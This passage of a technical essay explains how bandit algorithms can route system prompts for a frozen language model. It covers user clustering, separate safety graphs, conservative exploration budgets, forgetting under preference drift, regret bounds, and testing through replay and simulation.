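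CLUB can cut the link between two users and still keep them in the same cluster, because a cluster includes everyone connected by a chain of links. Suppose users A and C have made 400 requests each and their estimates are 0.8 apart. This distance exceeds their combined uncertainty of 0.26, so CLUB cuts their link. But a newcomer, B, has made 10 requests, and B's estimate lies halfway between theirs. B is 0.4 from each, which is within the combined uncertainty of 0.69, so CLUB keeps both of B's links. It therefore continues to pool A's feedback with C's, despite strong evidence that they differ.

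Gentile and colleagues prove that regret depends much more on the number of groups than on the number of users. If the groups were known in advance and equal in size, the bound would grow with $\sqrt{mT}$ for $m$ groups and $T$ requests. For 500 users in 5 groups, that is a tenth of the bound for learning about each user separately. Because CLUB has to discover the groups, its bound is larger by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{m}$, or 2.2 here. The proof assumes that everyone in a group has identical weights, that different groups are separated by some minimum distance, and that weights never change. CLUB also never restores a link it has removed, so if two groups disagree and later agree again, it still treats them as different.

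In tests on simulated users, CLUB always did better than either a single LinUCB for everybody or a separate one for each user. It also did better than both on data from the music service Last.fm, where many people listen to the same popular artists. On data from the bookmarking site Delicious, where users save very different pages, separate learners clearly did best. A prompt router that chooses among a few broad styles is probably more like the Last.fm case. Pooling feedback becomes less attractive as more of the available prompts serve specialized tastes.

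*Online Clustering of Dueling Bandits* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extends clustering to pairwise choices, with one algorithm for linear rewards and another that uses a neural network. The paper proves that sharing data between users improves the regret bounds in this setting too.

### The exploration needed to find the groups

To earn rewards, CLUB should keep choosing options that look good, but to tell users apart, it also needs their feedback on the other options. Suppose two groups both love plain prose, but one enjoys jokes and the other hates them. If the plain prompt does well with everyone, CLUB will soon stop trying the humorous one and may never detect the difference between the groups.

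Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Online Clustering of Bandits*, argue that this is a general weakness of algorithms that choose by upper confidence bounds. CLUB's proof gets around it with strong assumptions about how varied the available options are, and Li and colleagues doubt that any natural example satisfies all of them at once. Their own algorithm, UniCLUB, begins with a period of purely random choices and then continues much as CLUB does. The main term in the length of that period is

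$$4u \cdot \frac{512\,d}{\gamma^2 \lambda_x} \log\frac{u}{\delta}$$

where $u$ is the number of users, $d$ the number of features, $\gamma$ the smallest distance between groups, $\lambda_x$ a measure of how varied the options are, and $\delta$ an error probability. Groups half as far apart need four times as much random exploration.

The formula's constants are far too large for practical use. For 50 users, six features, a distance of 0.5 and an error probability of 5%, the formula requires about 100 million random choices, even if the options are as varied as possible. The experiments lasted at most 50,000 rounds, so their random period must have been much shorter. UniCLUB still modestly outperformed CLUB on one synthetic dataset and three built from ratings of films, businesses and music. Both did much better than algorithms that didn't group users. But the researchers had randomly assigned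 50 users to 10 groups and given everyone in a group its average preferences, so these users fell into clean groups, which real users may not.

UniCLUB requires $\gamma$ as an input, but an operator rarely knows it. A second version, PhaseUniCLUB, spreads the random choices over the whole run and tests for smaller and smaller differences. It also pools a user's feedback only with that of direct neighbours, so a newcomer like B can no longer link A to C. Because $\gamma$ is unknown, the bound on the reward lost while finding the groups now grows with $1/\gamma^5$, so halving the distance multiplies the bound by 32.

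The random choices are themselves a problem for a router that serves vulnerable people, because it would sometimes send the calorie prompt to patients just to find out whether they differ from gym-goers.

### Learning the groups from old records

An operator with logs from an earlier system can look for groups without experimenting on anyone. But the logs may hold only a few records per user. CLUB pools users until there is enough data to tell them apart, so with so few records it pools nearly everyone.

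Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Linear Bandits*, turn the rule around. Their algorithm Off-C²LUB starts with no links. It adds one only if both users have a minimum amount of data and

$$\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert < \hat\gamma - \alpha\,(c_i + c_j)$$

Here $c_i$ is again the uncertainty about user $i$, and $\hat\gamma$ is the largest difference the operator will overlook. With $\hat\gamma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, two users whose estimates are 0.1 apart stay unlinked if each estimate is uncertain by 0.25, because the right-hand side is zero. Once each uncertainty falls to 0.1, the right-hand side rises to 0.3 and the algorithm links them, whereas a cutting rule like CLUB's would have pooled their data all along.

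The algorithm also chooses more cautiously than LinUCB. It subtracts uncertainty from the predicted reward, because with a fixed set of records it can't learn anything by trying an uncertain option. In the earlier example, LinUCB with an exploration weight of 0.6 chose the little-known prompt Q over prompt P. Subtracting the same bonus instead of adding it would favour P by 0.63 to 0.41.

Liu and colleagues compared the two ways of linking on 1,000 users in 10 groups. They measured the suboptimality gap, which is the reward of the best available option minus the reward of the chosen one. When each user had 20 to 100 records, half of them held out for evaluation, starting without links reduced the gap by about a third on synthetic data, 56% on Yelp data and 41% on film ratings. With 1,000 records per user, there was almost no difference. The choice of $\hat\gamma$ matters when data are scarce.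 A large value brings in more data, but some of it comes from the wrong people. For decisions such as medical treatment, they recommend a low value, because using feedback from the wrong patients is more dangerous there than having too little feedback.

### CCLUB: one graph for utility, another for safety

CLUB and its successors judge similarity by a single reward, so they can't distinguish two groups that like the same prompt but face different risks from it. *Steering Frozen LLMs* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents CCLUB, a method designed for this case that selects system prompts for a frozen model. CCLUB keeps two graphs, one linking contexts in which prompts are similarly useful and another linking contexts in which they are similarly safe. It pools feedback only between contexts linked in both graphs.

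An assistant that gives diet advice might have three contexts, all linked for utility but only the first two linked for safety.

| Context | Own observations | Pooled by utility alone | Pooled where both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers asking about dieting | 40 | 500 | 100 |
| People recovering from an eating disorder | 60 | 500 | 100 |
| Adult gym-goers | 400 | 500 | 400 |

For the first two contexts, the router now has 100 observations instead of 500, so its uncertainty is $\sqrt{500/100}$, or about 2.2, times as wide. This caution mainly affects the small contexts, since the gym-goers' uncertainty grows by only 12%. The teenagers are still better off than with no pooling, which would leave the router with 40 observations and an uncertainty 1.6 times as wide as with 100.

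Separating the contexts prevents good results for gym-goers from hiding a danger to the others. Suppose the calorie prompt gives acceptable answers 99% of the time for gym-goers and 80% of the time in the other two contexts. Pooled over all 500 observations, the rate is 95.2%, so the prompt would pass a 95% safety threshold. When the contexts are separated, it clearly fails in the other two.

CCLUB earned 10.98% more cumulative reward than the systems Zhang, Dai and colleagues compared it with, and its average suboptimality gap was 14.42% smaller. If both figures describe the same comparison on the same scale, the competing system earned about 57% of the best available reward and CCLUB about 63%, which would be a useful gain but would leave plenty of room for improvement.

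This is the most direct evidence for prompt routing as a way to align a frozen model, but two percentages are limited evidence. They don't distinguish better answers from safer ones, or show whether anyone's preferences changed during the tests or whether any of the methods CCLUB was compared with was a fine-tuned model. They therefore can't support a claim that CCLUB keeps up with new norms or matches fine-tuning. The guarantees for CLUB, UniCLUB and PhaseUniCLUB all assume fixed preferences. CCLUB's regret proof would cover drift only if it dropped that assumption, and the gains in reward don't show whether it does.

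An operator who borrows the idea also has to decide what a missing link means. Harm is usually rare, so groups can easily look similar just because there is too little data to tell them apart. If a prompt produces a dangerous answer 1% of the time in some context, there is a 67% chance that 40 observations will include none. Even at a true rate of 7%, that would happen about one time in twenty. It therefore seems wise to start the safety graph with no links, as Liu and colleagues suggest, and add them based on deliberate tests with difficult requests before relying on live feedback. The utility graph can start fully linked, since a mistake there only makes answers less helpful.

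If the router uses LinUCB's bonus, separate pooling would make it experiment more in the contexts it had split off for safety. In the example, the bonus becomes 2.2 times as large for teenagers and patients. The system therefore has to restrict which prompts the router can try, as well as what it learns from other groups.

### Conservative bandits: a budget for exploration

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, limit what exploration may cost. They start from a default option whose average reward $\mu_0$ is well known, such as the system prompt already in use. At every moment, the router's total expected reward must be at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of what the default would have earned. The margin above this limit is the budget:

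$$Z_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{a_s} - (1-\epsilon)\,t\,\mu_0$$

With a default that averages 0.70 and a tolerated loss of 10%, the required average is 0.63. Each use of the default adds 0.07 to the budget. An untested prompt might earn nothing, which would use up 0.63 of the budget, so the router has to use the default nine times before it can try one.

Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, works as follows:

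1. It finds the option with the highest upper confidence bound, as an ordinary bandit would.
2. It works out what the budget would be after choosing that option, using the lowest plausible reward for everything except the default.
3. If the result isn't negative, it takes the option. Otherwise it uses the default.

As a new prompt produces good results, its lowest plausible reward rises. Once that passes 0.63, further trials no longer reduce the budget, and the router can use the prompt freely. Conservative UCB only adds to the worst-case regret, and Wu and colleagues prove that some increase is unavoidable. Using only the default until the budget is large enough for unrestricted exploration would be simpler, but it would multiply the worst-case regret.

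*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) adds features to the method. Its algorithm takes LinUCB's choice only if total reward would stay above the limit under the worst weights consistent with the data. The reward lost to this caution stays below a constant, however many requests arrive, because the router eventually learns enough to stop falling back on the default.

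But the guarantee covers the running total, not each answer, so nine good answers to gym-goers would offset one bad answer to a patient. Keeping a separate total for each context prevents this, although a patient could still receive a bad answer after nine other patients had received good ones. Stage-wise methods are stricter. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every choice to have an expected reward of at least a set fraction of the baseline's. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) shows how to enforce such a rule. Its algorithm picks the most promising action among those that meet the limit for all plausible weights. If there are none, or if it hasn't explored enough, it plays a cautious action with a random component small enough to stay within the limit. This last step suits adjustable quantities better than prompts,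 because a router can't use 95% of one prompt and 5% of another in the same answer. It would have to use the default prompt unchanged.

These methods still measure safety by the reward, but dangerous answers can earn high ratings. *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints* (2019) applies the safety constraint to a separate metric. One algorithm it tests finds the actions that satisfy this constraint, then takes the one with the highest upper confidence bound on reward. For the dietary assistant, users' ratings could supply the reward, and clinicians' judgments of a sample of answers could supply the safety metric.

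Even a strict limit on each choice applies only to average safety, so a prompt with an excellent expected score can occasionally produce a terrible answer. The guarantees also assume that rewards follow a fixed rule. If norms change, the default may stop being acceptable while the router still adds 0.07 to its budget each time it uses that default.

### Hard limits in high-risk contexts

Where one bad answer could do serious harm, the operator should decide in advance which prompts the router may use. The router then removes all other prompts before it calculates any estimate or bonus, so no amount of uncertainty or user enthusiasm can bring them back. The limits for the dietary assistant might look like this:

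| Context | Prompts the router may use | Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes and cooking | Whole approved pool | Ordinary bonus |
| Weight loss, healthy adults | Prompts that passed tests on dietary advice | Within a budget, compared with a default |
| Teenagers, or any sign of an eating disorder | One or two prompts reviewed by clinicians | None during live use |

The restrictions should also cover random exploration, including any random period meant to discover groups. In the last row, the router will learn almost nothing from live use, so improvements have to come from tests with written scenarios and expert reviewers. The system will adapt to these users more slowly, and its answers won't be able to suit them as well. If an operator puts too many contexts in the last row, the router will rarely choose between prompts.

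The limits also depend on the system recognizing the context. If it misses 5% of high-risk requests, those requests go to a router with looser rules. Every prompt in the pool must therefore be tolerable for a vulnerable user who is routed to it by mistake, and doubtful cases should go to the stricter row.

Loosening a limit should require fresh tests and a person's approval, but the system can tighten one automatically. If reviewers confirm that a prompt produced a harmful answer in one context, the system can suspend the prompt in every context linked to that one for utility, even without a safety link, until someone has investigated. If the alarm is false, users in those contexts lose access for a few days to a prompt they liked.

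## Following preferences after they change

Suppose a prompt has averaged 0.8 over 1,000 uses when users tire of its style, and from then on it earns 0.4. A rival prompt earns 0.6 throughout. A router that compares plain averages keeps using the old favorite, whose average after $n$ more uses is

$$\frac{1000 \times 0.8 + n \times 0.4}{1000 + n}$$

This average falls below 0.6 only after another 1,000 uses, by which time users have lost 200 points of reward. If the router multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by 0.997 at each request, it switches after 223 uses, and users lose about 45 points. Even an endless record of past success would delay the switch only to 231 uses. These calculations leave out exploration bonuses, which would usually make the switch happen sooner.

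If the rival improves instead, the feedback on the favorite stays the same, so the router has to explore as well as forget.

### Discounting and sliding windows

Discounting gives evidence from $k$ requests ago the weight $\gamma^k$, where the forgetting factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. In LinUCB, the router first shrinks every prompt's matrix $A_a$ and vector $b_a$:

$$A_a \leftarrow \gamma A_a + (1-\gamma)\lambda I, \qquad b_a \leftarrow \gamma b_a$$

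It then adds the new observation to the chosen prompt's record as usual. The term $(1-\gamma)\lambda I$ keeps the regularization from fading along with the data. Evidence loses half its weight in about $\ln 2/(1-\gamma)$ requests, or 231 when $\gamma$ is 0.997 and 69 when it is 0.99. This update follows Wang, Zhao and Zhou's *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (2026), except that they use one set of weights for all options. They show that one matrix is enough, whereas the algorithm in *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments* (2019) uses two.

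A sliding window ignores everything older than the last $W$ requests. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) analyzes both methods for bandits without features. *Ballad* (2026), which chooses among language models rather than prompts, uses the window version:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \left( \bar r_a^{W} + \beta \sqrt{\frac{\log \min(t,W)}{n_a^{W}}} \right)$$

$\bar r_a^W$ is the option's average reward within the window, $n_a^W$ is the number of times the router chose it in the window, and $\beta$ sets the amount of exploration. An option with no uses in the window gets an infinite score, so the router has to try it again. With 20 prompts and a window of 500 requests, these forced trials take up about 4% of traffic. In the opening example, the favorite's average would fall below 0.6 after 250 uses with this window.

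A window requires the system to store each recent observation, while discounting needs only running totals. The extra storage is trivial for a prompt router, but the system has to keep a record of individual reactions.

The simplest method is to discard all past data on a schedule. *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) restarts a LinUCB-style algorithm every $H$ requests and proves that this has the same guarantee as windows and discounting. In a live service, though, each restart would expose users to a new round of nearly random prompts, even if their preferences hadn't changed.

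### Detecting a change and restarting

Windows and discounting reduce the influence of old data at the same rate whether preferences are stable or changing. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) calls them passively adaptive, in contrast to methods that look for a change and then react. One of the latter, CUSUM-UCB, runs a cumulative-sum test on each option's rewards and resets only the history of the option that changed.

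A simple version of the test compares each reward $r$ with the prompt's established average $\hat\mu$:

$$g \leftarrow \max(0,\; g + \hat\mu - r - \varepsilon)$$

The total $g$ starts at zero, and an alarm goes off when it passes a threshold $h$. The slack $\varepsilon$ keeps small fluctuations from adding up. Suppose the established average is 0.8, the slack 0.1 and the threshold 10. While the average stays at 0.8, each use pushes the total down by 0.1 on average, so it stays near zero. If the average then drops to 0.4, each use adds 0.3 on average, and the alarm goes off after about 33 uses.

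That is much faster than discounting, but the test is less suited to gradual declines. It ignores any fall smaller than the slack, and if the established average keeps including new rewards, it falls with them. A lower threshold catches more changes but causes more false alarms, each of which discards good data. The test also can't detect a change in a prompt the router has stopped using.

### Trying neglected prompts again

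*ParetoBandit*, the model router whose warm start limits the weight of old data, handles neglected options by inflating their uncertainty:

$$v_a = \frac{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}{\max(\gamma^{k_a},\, 1/200)}$$

The exploration bonus is $\alpha\sqrt{v_a}$. The count $k_a$ is the number of requests since the router last chose option $a$ or received feedback on it, whichever is more recent. If the count ignored the last choice, the router might keep retrying a prompt whose ratings are delayed.

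In the earlier example with prompts P and Q, LinUCB with an exploration weight of 0.3 never returned to Q. With this inflation and a forgetting factor of 0.997, it would try Q after Q had gone unused for about 230 requests. The router would then resume using Q immediately if the user liked the answer, or wait about another 400 requests before trying Q again if the user disliked it.

The 200 in the formula caps the bonus at about 14 times its normal size, which an option reaches after about 1,760 idle requests. Without the cap, the bonus would eventually outweigh any price, and the router would pick expensive models just because it hadn't used them for a while. Prompts differ less in price, but the cap still helps by keeping out prompts that clearly fail. In the same example, a prompt that averaged 0.1 over 100 uses could never score above about 0.52, well below P.

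Discounting alone doesn't always make the router return to neglected prompts. If the router replenishes the regularization at each step, as in the update above, a neglected prompt's estimate shrinks towards zero while its bonus grows. With an exploration weight of 0.3, the sum of Q's estimate and bonus would fall, and the router would never try it. The theoretical algorithm avoids this with a larger exploration weight.

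Evidence of harm should keep its full weight as it ages. Otherwise, the router would eventually discount an old safety failure and choose the same prompt again for the same kind of user.

### Preferences that come back

Forgetting works badly for recurring shifts, such as students wanting full answers only before exams. If the assistant gets 5,000 requests between exam periods and uses a forgetting factor of 0.997, evidence from one exam period will have less than a millionth of its original weight by the next. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, also argue that for agents with fixed weights, old evidence can become misleading and then useful again when earlier conditions return.

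The operator can save the router's estimates at the end of each period and load them when that period returns. If the timing is known, a calendar feature may be enough. If it isn't, the router can check which saved estimates best predict recent rewards. *Weighted Linear Bandits* describes dLinUCB, an algorithm that keeps a pool of models in this way and adds a new one when none fits. Tastes may have changed in the meantime, so the router should give the saved estimates limited weight, as with any other warm start.

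| Change | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Discounting | Noisy estimates if forgetting is too fast |
| Abrupt | Change detection with restart, or a short window | False alarms, lost data |
| Recurring | Saved estimates | Loading the wrong ones |
| Improvement in an unused prompt | Extra exploration | Worse answers during trials |

### ParetoBandit's drift experiments

*ParetoBandit* combines discounting, extra exploration and a budget controller. Its forgetting update waits until an option gets new feedback, then applies all the missed discounts at once:

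$$A_a \leftarrow \gamma^{m} A_a + x x^\top, \qquad b_a \leftarrow \gamma^{m} b_a + r x$$

Here $m$ is the number of requests since the option's last update. The result is the same as discounting at every step without adding regularization back.

The router chose among Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1,824 benchmark questions. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, had already scored all the answers. Each drift experiment had three phases of 608 questions: normal conditions, a sudden change and a return to normal.

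In the quality experiment, Mistral's average score dropped by about 18%, to 0.75, with no change in price. Under a moderate budget, the router cut Mistral's share of requests from 71% to 50%. When Mistral recovered, its share rose only to 54%, although the overall reward returned to 97.5% of its original level. The router shifted away from a declining model faster than it shifted back to a recovered one, as expected when it gets feedback only on the models it uses. In further runs with drops of different sizes, the router regained at least 97% of its earlier reward after drops of up to about 17% when it had 608 questions to recover, and up to about 30% when it had 1,216.

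When Gemini became almost free in the price experiment, the average reward rose by 0.071 under the tightest budget and by 0.018 under the loosest. Costs stayed down mainly because of the budget controller. A version with forgetting but no controller spent up to 5.5 times the limit once the old price returned.

The forgetting update and the cap can carry over to prompts, since neither depends on what the options are. The price result mostly doesn't, because nobody announces a change of taste the way a company announces its prices. The quality result is closer to a change of taste, since the router had to infer the drop in quality from rewards alone. But Mistral got worse on all kinds of questions at once, whereas a change of taste may affect only one group of users or one kind of request.

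The feedback was also unusually good, since every question immediately produced a score without random noise. If only 2% of users rate an answer, 231 requests produce about five ratings, so a factor of 0.997 per request would leave the router with almost no evidence. The operator could discount once per rating instead, but older ratings would then lose very little weight during a month with few new ones.

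### PREFER: lag and lock-in

Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, tested a system on preferences that did change, though only in simulation. PREFER chooses sentences from product reviews, and a frozen language model rewrites them as a summary for a particular shopper. It therefore selects evidence, not prompts. For each shopper, it keeps weights $w_k$ for ten aspects of a product, and updates them after each rating:

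$$w_k \leftarrow \frac{w_k\, e^{\eta f z_k}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{\eta f z_j}}$$

Here $f$ is the rating minus a recent average, $z_k$ is the share of the chosen evidence that concerned aspect $k$, and $\eta$ is the step size. A rating above that average raises the weights of the aspects the summary emphasized. A minimum weight keeps any aspect from disappearing, so the system can return to it later.

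In the drift test, a simulated shopper's interest moved steadily from one aspect to another. Roy and colleagues compared a variant that always took the highest-scoring sentences with one that added random noise to the scores. Both lagged behind the change because they could learn only after showing a summary. The noisy variant then gradually shifted its weight to the new aspect, while the deterministic one recovered only weakly. The proposed explanation is lock-in. A system that keeps choosing evidence about the old aspect can learn from poor ratings that this aspect matters less, but not which other aspect matters more.

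The size of the difference may be specific to this setup. In a separate test with fixed preferences, the deterministic variant gained almost nothing from feedback with ten aspects, the number used in the drift test, but gained clearly with five or fifteen. PREFER's noise and step size shrink as interactions accumulate, so it would presumably follow a late shift more slowly than an early one. In another experiment, human participants chose the tailored summary over a generic one in 69.9% of comparisons, but the scenarios were fixed and the experiment didn't test adaptation.

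A prompt router can get stuck on one prompt in the same way. If it always uses the formal prompt, falling ratings don't show whether users now want plain prose, shorter answers or more examples.

### What regret bounds promise

LinUCB and Thompson sampling have sublinear bounds on ordinary regret, meaning that the bounds grow more slowly than the number of requests $T$, so average regret per request shrinks towards zero. But ordinary regret compares a router with the best fixed rule, so a router can meet such a bound without ever adapting to changes in preferences.

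A policy that performs very well while preferences are stable can fail to track them when they change. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies* proves that if a policy's regret over $T$ requests grows only logarithmically when nothing changes, its regret must be of at least order $T/\log T$ when abrupt changes are possible. Such a policy tries an inferior option only about $\log T$ times. For 10,000 requests, that is roughly nine times if we ignore constants, so the gaps between tries average about 1,100 requests, and the option could become the best during a gap without the router detecting it.

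Bounds on dynamic regret take the amount of change into account. If $\theta_t$ is the list of weights that determines rewards at request $t$, the total drift is

$$P_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \lVert \theta_t - \theta_{t-1} \rVert$$

A single jump of size 1 and 1,000 steps of 0.001 in the same direction both give a total drift of 1. For $d$ features, Wang and colleagues prove that discounting keeps dynamic regret within the order of

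$$d^{3/4}\, P_T^{1/4}\, T^{3/4}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, unless the drift is negligible. Dividing by $T$ shows that the bound on average regret per request depends on $(P_T/T)^{1/4}$, the fourth root of the average drift. If preferences keep moving at a steady pace, this bound never shrinks, however long the router runs. Slowing the drift by a factor of 16 halves it.

Early papers claimed a better rate, $P_T^{1/3} T^{2/3}$, which would have matched the known limit on what any algorithm can guarantee. Zhao and colleagues found an error in the proof, which treated a matrix that need not be symmetric as if it had the properties of a symmetric one. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) also derives the weaker rate for sliding windows. With 10,000 requests and a total drift of 1, the correction raises the bound from about 460 to 1,000, ignoring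 constants and the number of features. It remains unclear whether the algorithms perform worse than first claimed or just need a better proof.

The MASTER algorithm reaches the best possible rate without knowing the drift in advance, by restarting when it detects enough change. But its proof requires the same set of options in every round, whereas a prompt router's features change with each request. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) addresses this more realistic case, including contextual bandits, by treating drift as an error in a fixed linear model.

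PREFER's bound also grows with total drift, but it applies to a substitute loss computed from whichever evidence the system showed. Roy and colleagues state that the bound doesn't guarantee that the system will recover a user's true preferences or choose the best evidence.

*A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) also raises a conceptual objection to dynamic regret, which depends on a hidden sequence of average rewards that can be defined in different ways. Suppose two prompts each please users half the time, independently and at random. If we say both have a constant average of 0.5, any router has zero regret. If we say each average jumps randomly between 0 and 1, the best choice at each moment would earn 0.75 on average, and every router appears to lose 0.25 per request. Nobody could have predicted the jumps, so it is unfair to fault the router for that loss.

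### Choosing the forgetting rate

Forgetting makes estimates noisier even when preferences stay the same. With a factor of 0.997, a prompt that the router uses for every request has the equivalent of about 670 equally weighted ratings, however long it has been in use. If 70% of users like its answers, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for a plain average over 10,000 ratings. If the router divides its requests equally among 20 prompts, each has the equivalent of only 33 ratings and a standard error of 8 points, so the router will often rank the worse of two prompts higher when their approval rates differ by 5 points.

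In *ParetoBandit*, forgetting lowered measured performance by only about 0.08% under stable conditions. The loss would probably be larger for prompts, because the cheapest model in the paper was far worse than the other two and the scores had no random noise.

If the number of abrupt changes $C$ is known, the 2019 paper on change detection gives these settings for bandits without features:

$$\gamma = 1 - \tfrac14\sqrt{C/T}, \qquad W = 2\sqrt{T \ln T / C}$$

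For four changes in 10,000 requests, the discount factor is 0.995 or the window is about 300 requests. For gradual drift, Wang and colleagues recommend $\gamma = 1-\sqrt{P_T/(dT)}$. With six features ($d$) and a total drift ($P_T$) of 1 over the same 10,000 requests ($T$), this gives about 0.996. Operators rarely know these quantities in advance.

Zhao and colleagues use another bandit to choose among several restart periods, each twice as long as the last. This preserves the theoretical guarantee without requiring knowledge of the drift, but it learns slowly. With six features and 10,000 requests, each trial of a restart period lasts 600 requests, which leaves about 17 trials to compare roughly eight candidate periods.

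A more practical approach is to decide how quickly the router must react. *ParetoBandit* starts from the number of requests after which new evidence should outweigh the initial data:

$$T_{\text{adapt}} = -\frac{\log\big(n_{\text{eff}}(1-\gamma)+1\big)}{\log \gamma}$$

With a factor of 0.997 and initial data worth 1,164 observations, this takes 500 requests. The tuning procedure fixes this horizon, then tests different forgetting factors and exploration weights under stable conditions and a simulated failure. It plots the two scores and picks the setting at the bend in the curve, beyond which a small gain in one score means a large loss in the other. Tuning on stable data alone selected a factor of 1, which means no forgetting. An operator who tunes a router only on logs from a stable month is likely to make the same mistake.

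### When no prompt in the pool fits

Sometimes users remain unhappy even when the router adapts as well as it can. A typical sign is that the router keeps switching prompts while the average reward stays low. Faster forgetting would only make it switch more often.

To check whether the pool still has a good enough prompt, the operator can set a minimum acceptable reward and compare it with the best prompt's recent results. Suppose the minimum is 0.65 and, since the shift, the router has tried four prompts 100 times each on the same kind of request. Their averages are 0.45, 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52, with standard errors of about 0.05. Even the best prompt's true average is probably below 0.62, so the operator should look for a new prompt. If the router has tried some prompts only five times, it is too early to conclude that the pool lacks a good enough one.

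*Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) proposes collecting comparable data on several options for some requests, to tell a routing mistake from a change in model quality. The operator of a prompt router could do this by answering a random 1% of requests with every prompt in the pool and asking people to rate all the answers. If a prompt the router rarely chooses gets good ratings, the router is choosing badly, but if every prompt gets poor ratings, the problem is something other than routing.

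The operator can then show current users some answers saved from before the shift. If users rate these poorly too, their preferences have probably changed, and the operator needs a new prompt. If users still like the old answers, the provider may have updated the model without announcing it, in which case the operator needs to retest the whole pool of prompts.

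## Testing a router in simulation and with real users

A sensible order is to replay old logs first, then run the router on simulated users, and then give it a small share of real traffic. Replay is inexpensive and uses real reactions, but only to prompts that an earlier system chose. Simulation is the best place to test adaptation because the operator can change users' preferences at a known moment, though simulated users may not react as people do. A live trial measures how real people react to the router's choices, but it exposes them to the router's mistakes, and the operator can't control when their preferences change.

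### Replaying logged choices

Replay estimates how a new router would have done on requests that an old one handled. Averaging each prompt's past ratings doesn't work, because the old router picked prompts for particular kinds of request. Inverse propensity scoring corrects for this:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{p_i}\, r_i$$

For logged request $i$, $x_i$ stands for the features, $a_i$ for the prompt the old router chose, $p_i$ for the probability of that choice, and $r_i$ for the reward. The numerator is the probability that the new router would choose the same prompt.

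Suppose the old router handled 100 emails and 100 contracts, and gave the plain prompt to emails with probability 0.9 and to contracts with probability 0.1. Users liked 72 of the 90 plain emails and 3 of the 10 plain contracts, so the prompt's raw approval rate is 75%. A router that always used it would meet far more contracts and do worse. In the formula, each liked contract counts ten times:

$$\frac{72/0.9 + 3/0.1}{200} = \frac{80 + 30}{200} = 0.55$$

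The system has to log the probabilities because these weights depend on them. In this example, an operator could recover them by counting, but a real router's probabilities differ from request to request and change as it learns. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, had to reconstruct them with trained classifiers. For the choice of tools, the reconstructed probabilities were off by about 16 percentage points on average. Such an error could turn a true probability of 0.10 into 0.26 and reduce the record's weight from 10 to below 4.

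Every prompt the new router might use also needs some chance of appearing in the logs. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) shows that the estimate is then correct on average for any policy. If the old router had never tried the plain prompt on contracts, the formula would have returned 0.40 instead of 0.55. LinUCB's logs usually don't meet this condition, because it doesn't choose prompts at random.

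Rare choices make the estimate noisy even when their probabilities are above zero. One more liked contract would raise the estimate from 0.55 to 0.60. In *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out that, when choosing prompts for a frozen model, the problem grows with the size of the pool. Their method compares the texts that prompts produce, so a rating for one answer also counts towards other prompts likely to have produced a similar one. They report a fivefold improvement in a test on personalized film descriptions.

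### Where replay goes wrong

A router that learns needs a different kind of replay, because each of its choices depends on the feedback it has received so far. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, used logs from a period when Yahoo showed articles at random. For each record, they ran the algorithm to get its choice. If the choice matched the logged article, the algorithm received the reward and learned from it. Otherwise, they skipped the record. The results agreed well with live tests on Yahoo's front page.

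With 20 prompts, this method uses only about one record in 20. Nicol, Mary and Preux (2014) explain the problem this causes when tastes change, in *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques*. If a preference lasted for 2,000 requests, the replayed router gets only about 100 to learn it from, as if tastes changed 20 times faster. Longer logs don't help, because the extra records come from later periods with other tastes. A crude router that learns fast can therefore beat one that would have done better in live use. Nicol and colleagues enlarge the log by resampling it and adding a little noise to the features. If tastes shifted at a known point, an operator would presumably have to resample the records from before and after it separately, to avoid mixing old and new tastes.

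Even an accurate replay only shows how a router would have performed in the past. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, predict future rewards mainly from records that share a time feature with the date of interest, such as the season or the day of the week. A tutoring service could use last year's exam weeks to predict this year's, but its logs would contain no records of preferences that nobody has had before.

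Replay also fails when a choice changes what happens next. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, switched coding agents from one model to another partway through a task, then compared the actual outcome with the outcome predicted from the logs. After an early switch, only 3% to 8% of the logged steps were still valid. Replay was wrong in all five cases where it predicted success or the switched agent succeeded. The sample is small because the agents seldom succeeded. An operator who switches prompts mid-conversation would have the same problem, but replay remains sound when each conversation has one prompt and one reward.

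### Simulated users with a planned shift

In a simulation, the operator sets the users' preferences, lets the router learn them, and then changes them without giving the router any signal. Separate runs should cover an abrupt change, a gradual one, a return to an old preference, and a change in one group only. A run with no change shows how much performance the router loses by forgetting old feedback. Another useful run changes only the mix of users, which should hardly affect a router that accounts for their groups. ParetoBandit's drift tests are a good template, although their router chose between language models rather than prompts.

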